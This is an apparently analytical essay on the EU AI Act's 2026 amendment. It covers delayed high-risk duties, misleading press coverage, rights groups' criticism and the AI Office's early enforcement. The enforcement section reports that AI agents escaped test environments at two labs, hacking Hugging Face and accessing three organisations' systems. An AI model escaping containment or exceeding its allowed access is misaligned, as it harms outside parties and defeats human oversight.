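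The bet would have narrowly succeeded. In August 2026 the high-risk duties did not begin, and the literacy duty already had its softer wording. The company also had clearer permission to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to find and correct bias in the tool. However, the transparency duties began on 2 August. If the tool included a chatbot that answered applicants' questions, the company had to design it so that applicants knew they were talking to a machine. This duty did not apply to a tool that only ranked CVs.

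If the tool writes messages to applicants, the company must also mark that text in machine-readable form from 2 December 2026, when the extra time for older systems ends. A version launched after 2 August must comply from the start. The new ban on sexual images also begins on 2 December but in practice does not affect a CV tool.

From 2 December 2027, makers of high-risk AI tools for employers must meet all the duties the Act sets for them. These include managing risks, keeping logs, giving employers proper instructions, meeting accuracy and security requirements, and completing a conformity assessment.

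This company may still escape the duties, because they cover a tool already on the market before that date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The original Act contained the same exemption with a cut-off of 2 August 2026, so the delay gives makers 16 more months to launch tools that can benefit from it. The extra time helps makers less if they often redesign their software. Tools intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

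### Reports of a "halt" and a postponement

Some coverage of the July 2025 letter made the requested pause sound final. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025) reported that companies had called on the Commission "to halt" the Act, and mentioned the two-year limit only in the next paragraph. *European CEOs Urge Brussels to Halt Landmark AI Act* (2025), a notice by the law firm Cooley about a Financial Times article, uses the same verb in its heading but correctly refers to a two-year pause in the text below. "Halt" can mean a temporary stop, so neither text is plainly false, but a reader who saw only the heading could not have known that the companies wanted the law to resume.

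After 19 November, the more common mistake was to treat the proposal as a decision. The Conservative's *EU Has Postponed the AI Act* (2025), an opinion article, is dated 22 November 2025, three days after the proposal and eight months before the amendment became law. Its headline is wrong about the timing and extent of the change. The opening sentence limits the claim to the high-risk rules but still states that their implementation "has been delayed". The article does not mention that Parliament and the Council had yet to vote.

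News agencies were more careful in the text than in the headline. Mukherjee and Meijer (2025) wrote in the Reuters story *EU to delay 'high risk' AI rules until 2027* that the Commission had "proposed" delaying "some provisions" and that the plan still faced debate and votes. Their headline correctly limited the delay to the "high risk" rules but presented it as settled. A human rights website that reposted the story correctly called the delay a proposal in its heading but applied it to the whole "AI Act".

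Lawyers had warned clients against such shortcuts from the beginning. In June 2025 DLA Piper (2025) advised companies to work to the published timetable "rather than banking on the possible delayed entry into force". After the amendment became law, National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) called it a mistake to view the Omnibus as "a broad pause on AI regulation in Europe". Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) pointed out that the amendment did not suspend duties that already applied, such as the bans and the rules for general-purpose models.

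Between the Council's approval of the amendment and its publication in the Official Journal, the firm LetsLaw wrote that the idea of an Act "on hold until 2027" had caught on. It said the most widespread misreading it was seeing was that the whole Act had been delayed, when the delay applied to the high-risk rules. Many organisations, it added, still had no record of training their staff in AI, because they assumed that the general postponement had weakened that duty. This fits Virkkunen's warning that talk of delay would make companies less willing to comply, but the evidence is thin, since LetsLaw sells compliance advice and gives no figures.

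The correction also contains errors. LetsLaw says that the reform does not affect the literacy duty "in any way" and leaves Article 99, on penalties, untouched, but the Omnibus amended both. The companies that had skipped their training correctly believed that lawmakers were softening the duty, but they still could not ignore it.

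## Whether a delayed and weakened law counts as an abandoned one

Someone can accept that the AI Act is still in force and argue that the EU has given it up all the same. The argument goes like this:

1. The Commission dropped the liability rules that were meant to accompany the Act.
2. Parliament and the Council postponed the high-risk duties, the core of the Act, before those duties had ever applied.
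3. Lawmakers who have postponed a duty once can postpone it again.
4. A law whose core never applies exists only on paper, so the EU has scrapped it in substance.

The first three statements are largely true, but the conclusion holds only if the high-risk duties never apply, and so far that is only a possibility.

The loss of the liability draft matters least to whether the AI Act has been abandoned. Without the draft, people harmed by AI may find it harder to win compensation, but authorities can investigate and fine companies under the Act as before. The Act now depends more on those authorities, so the argument that it has been abandoned gets stronger if they do little to enforce it.

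### The postponed duties

Digital rights groups make the most detailed case against the delay. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by nine organisations including Amnesty International, calls the amendment "a rollback of AI safeguards before they even apply". The groups point out that employers, schools, police forces and migration authorities already use AI, and that the people affected must now wait longer for protection. AlgorithmWatch, one of the nine, writes in its own summary, also titled *The AI Omnibus*, that delaying safeguards "is not a neutral administrative step".

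For some systems the delay could amount to a permanent exemption, because the duties will not cover products already on the market unless their design changes significantly. According to the preamble to the amending regulation, one unit lawfully sold before the deadline covers every later unit of the same type and model. A company could therefore sell its first copy in November 2027 and go on selling the unchanged product to private customers for years. ECNL, a non-profit that works on civic freedoms, predicts in *AI Omnibus* (2026) that providers will therefore rush non-compliant systems to market. The delay's effect on these systems is probably the best evidence for the claim of abandonment, although the exemption itself dates from 2024.

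It is fair to call the high-risk duties the "core" of the Act, since they are its most demanding part, but the word is misleading if it suggests that little else matters. The bans, the rules for general-purpose models and most transparency duties apply now. In October 2026 the European Parliament's research service described the Act as a law that "already applies in part and will take full effect in 2028".

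### The chance of a second delay

The problems that lawmakers cited in 2026 remain. According to the same European Parliament briefing, the Commission asked the European standards bodies in May 2023 to deliver standards for high-risk systems by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

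Late standards would not prevent the duties from applying, however. Caroli points out in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus* that the standards are voluntary and that companies can show compliance in other ways. The law does require each member state to have an enforcement structure, and those structures were incomplete when Caroli was writing. They could therefore be a better excuse for a second delay than late standards.

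The Commission's review of EU digital rules will also give it an occasion to propose moving the December 2027 date. It plans to adopt this "fitness check" in the first quarter of 2027, according to the Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus*. The AI Omnibus took about eight months to get from proposal to law. At that pace, a new proposal would have to appear by about April 2027, just after the review, to become law in time. EDRi and its partners fear that companies will learn to treat the period before a rule applies as "a de facto second legislative arena".

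So far the Commission is preparing for the current start date. In November 2026 it published a draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment, in which some users of high-risk systems must examine the effects on people's rights before they start using them. Uuk reports that the Commission is taking comments until 15 January 2027 and that the duty applies from 2 December 2027. The Commission does not appear to have proposed a second delay.

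Even a second delay would leave the duties in the law if it set a new fixed date. It would be fair to call the law abandoned if lawmakers removed the dates altogether, or if they postponed them every time the duties were about to start. It is too early to see such a pattern after one 16-month postponement.

EU institutions may also struggle to give up the Act even if they want to. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, an essay hostile to the law, argues that the Commission and Parliament have little money to spend, so their officials and politicians build careers by making rules. It adds that giving up the Act would require those who fought over its details to admit a mistake. The essay quotes Gabriele Mazzini, the Act's principal drafter at the Commission, who wanted to "stop it and undo what already applies" or else change it substantially.

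The essay appeared before the Commission proposed the AI Omnibus, which partly contradicts it. The essay complained that earlier simplification packages did not reopen the substance of digital laws, and the Commission then reopened the AI Act. But lawmakers kept most of the Act despite pressure from industry, some governments and the United States, which fits the essay's broader argument. The essay also notes that the Commission could stop large parts of the law from applying by reclassifying systems as less risky. Parliament or the Council could block such a step, but it would attract less attention than a repeal.

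### What the critics say about the changes

The lawmakers say in the preamble that the amendment makes compliance easier "without reducing the level of protection". The law firm Kennedys similarly read the Commission's original proposal as changing timing and procedure but not the substantive obligations for high-risk systems.

That is too generous to the final text. Besides softening the duty to train staff, lawmakers cut back a public register. If a provider decides that its system is not high-risk even though it is meant for a listed use such as hiring, it must enter the system in an EU database. The Commission wanted to abolish this requirement. Parliament and the Council kept it, but the entry no longer has to include why the provider exempted itself or in which countries the system is available. Authorities can still demand the provider's full assessment, but a journalist or a rejected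 job applicant cannot, and would have little information with which to challenge it.

ECNL nevertheless counts the survival of the register as a success, and says "many of the worst suggested changes did not prevail". EDRi and its partners also welcome the decision to keep fundamental rights impact assessments. Much of their anger concerns the process. They say the Commission consulted mainly industry, produced no robust impact assessment and bypassed the advisory forum that the Act provides for. They asked Parliament to reject the Omnibus and so keep the 2024 text. They complain that the EU weakened a law worth defending, but they do not say the law has gone.

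ECNL sees a bigger threat in a separate proposal, the Data Omnibus, which was still under negotiation in May 2026. It would narrow the definition of personal data in the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. The AI Act relies on the GDPR's concept of profiling, the automated evaluation of people based on their personal data, to define some banned and high-risk uses. If a company could claim that its data was not personal, it could also claim that it was not profiling anyone, and so avoid duties under the AI Act even though the Act's text had not changed.

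Raposo, who considers the Act too demanding, faults the amendment for delaying the high-risk rules while leaving their design largely alone. An analysis on Jean Monnet Saar, an EU law site, criticised the proposal's "piecemeal approach" and found the changes hard to interpret even for specialists. The Good Lobby wrote in September 2026 that the package might have complicated the rules further.

These criticisms are compatible. A delay can leave people unprotected for longer, as the rights groups say, and still leave companies facing the same difficult rules when it ends, as Raposo says. The two sides disagree about whether the rules were good to begin with.

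### Machinery and missing authorities

AI in machinery is a harder case, because lawmakers both delayed the duties and moved it to the machinery law. By August 2028, the Commission must add matching requirements to that law, covering risk management, data quality, human oversight, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. The list does not include Article 26 of the Act, which sets duties for employers and others who use high-risk systems.

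EDRi and its partners object that machinery law deals with physical safety and is a poor fit for problems such as bias or the surveillance of workers. Some of those problems should remain under the Act, because Annex III separately lists systems that allocate tasks or monitor workers, and the carve-out applies only to systems that count as high-risk because they are part of a regulated product. For the rest, lawmakers have removed duties from the Act and promised a replacement. If the Commission delivers it on time, most of the protection will have moved to another law. If not, the EU will have abandoned this part of the Act, at least until the replacement arrives.

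Duties can also be in force where nobody is ready to enforce them. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) acknowledges effective enforcement depends on governments designating national authorities and giving them enough resources. A lawyer quoted by Silicon Continent suggested that some countries might deliberately keep their authorities weak to attract AI companies.

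Suppose a company in such a country runs a chatbot that poses as a human adviser. It has been breaking the law since 2 August 2026, but no one stops it. For a customer who is deceived today, this is not much better than having no law. But because the law has not been repealed, a new authority or a change of government could still stop the company.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has more direct control over general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to evaluate them, restrict their access to the EU market and fine providers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Just before these powers took effect, Soares (2026) wrote in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the first months would help show whether the Act would become meaningful or remain largely "a set of obligations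 on paper".

The office is small for the job: a Commission official told Soares that it had 145 staff, including 34 in the regulation and compliance team and 38 in the AI safety team. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff, subject to the 2027 budget. The Commission also faces political pressure from Washington. After the EU announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, Donald Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies.

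The AI Office's first reported use of its powers came within weeks. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) cited an interview in which Virkkunen confirmed that the Commission had asked selected developers for information on cybersecurity, safety and copyright. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. During the summer, AI agents had escaped from both companies' test environments. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's agents gained access to the systems of three organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that both companies had volunteered documents, but that the AI Office found them insufficient.

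Uuk reports that the Commission later asked for more detail on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month, though Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that they could slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have fined any provider of a general-purpose model.

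Requests for information are a modest start, and they don't resolve the complaint about the high-risk duties, which are a different part of the Act. But they show that the Commission is using the law against two of the world's most prominent AI companies, four months after it gained the power to do so.

The Commission may not get far with these cases, because the Act exempts research, testing and development. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes from a test. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews report, quotes an unnamed Commission official who accepted that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase,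 but argued that it becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face has customers in the EU. The Commission compares the incident to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The Commission could also argue that the companies fell short before the escapes, since Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The European Commission (2026) has said that providers must evaluate advanced models and assess safeguards "before the models are placed on the EU market", so at least some of the Act's duties apply before release. It is less clear that they cover a model that was still in testing when it escaped.

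If Scannell is right, the Commission will be unable to punish the escapes themselves because of an exemption that lawmakers wrote into the Act in 2024 and that the Omnibus did not change. But the Commission is arguing for a broader reading of the Act than Scannell and other lawyers accept, which it would have little reason to do if it had abandoned the law.
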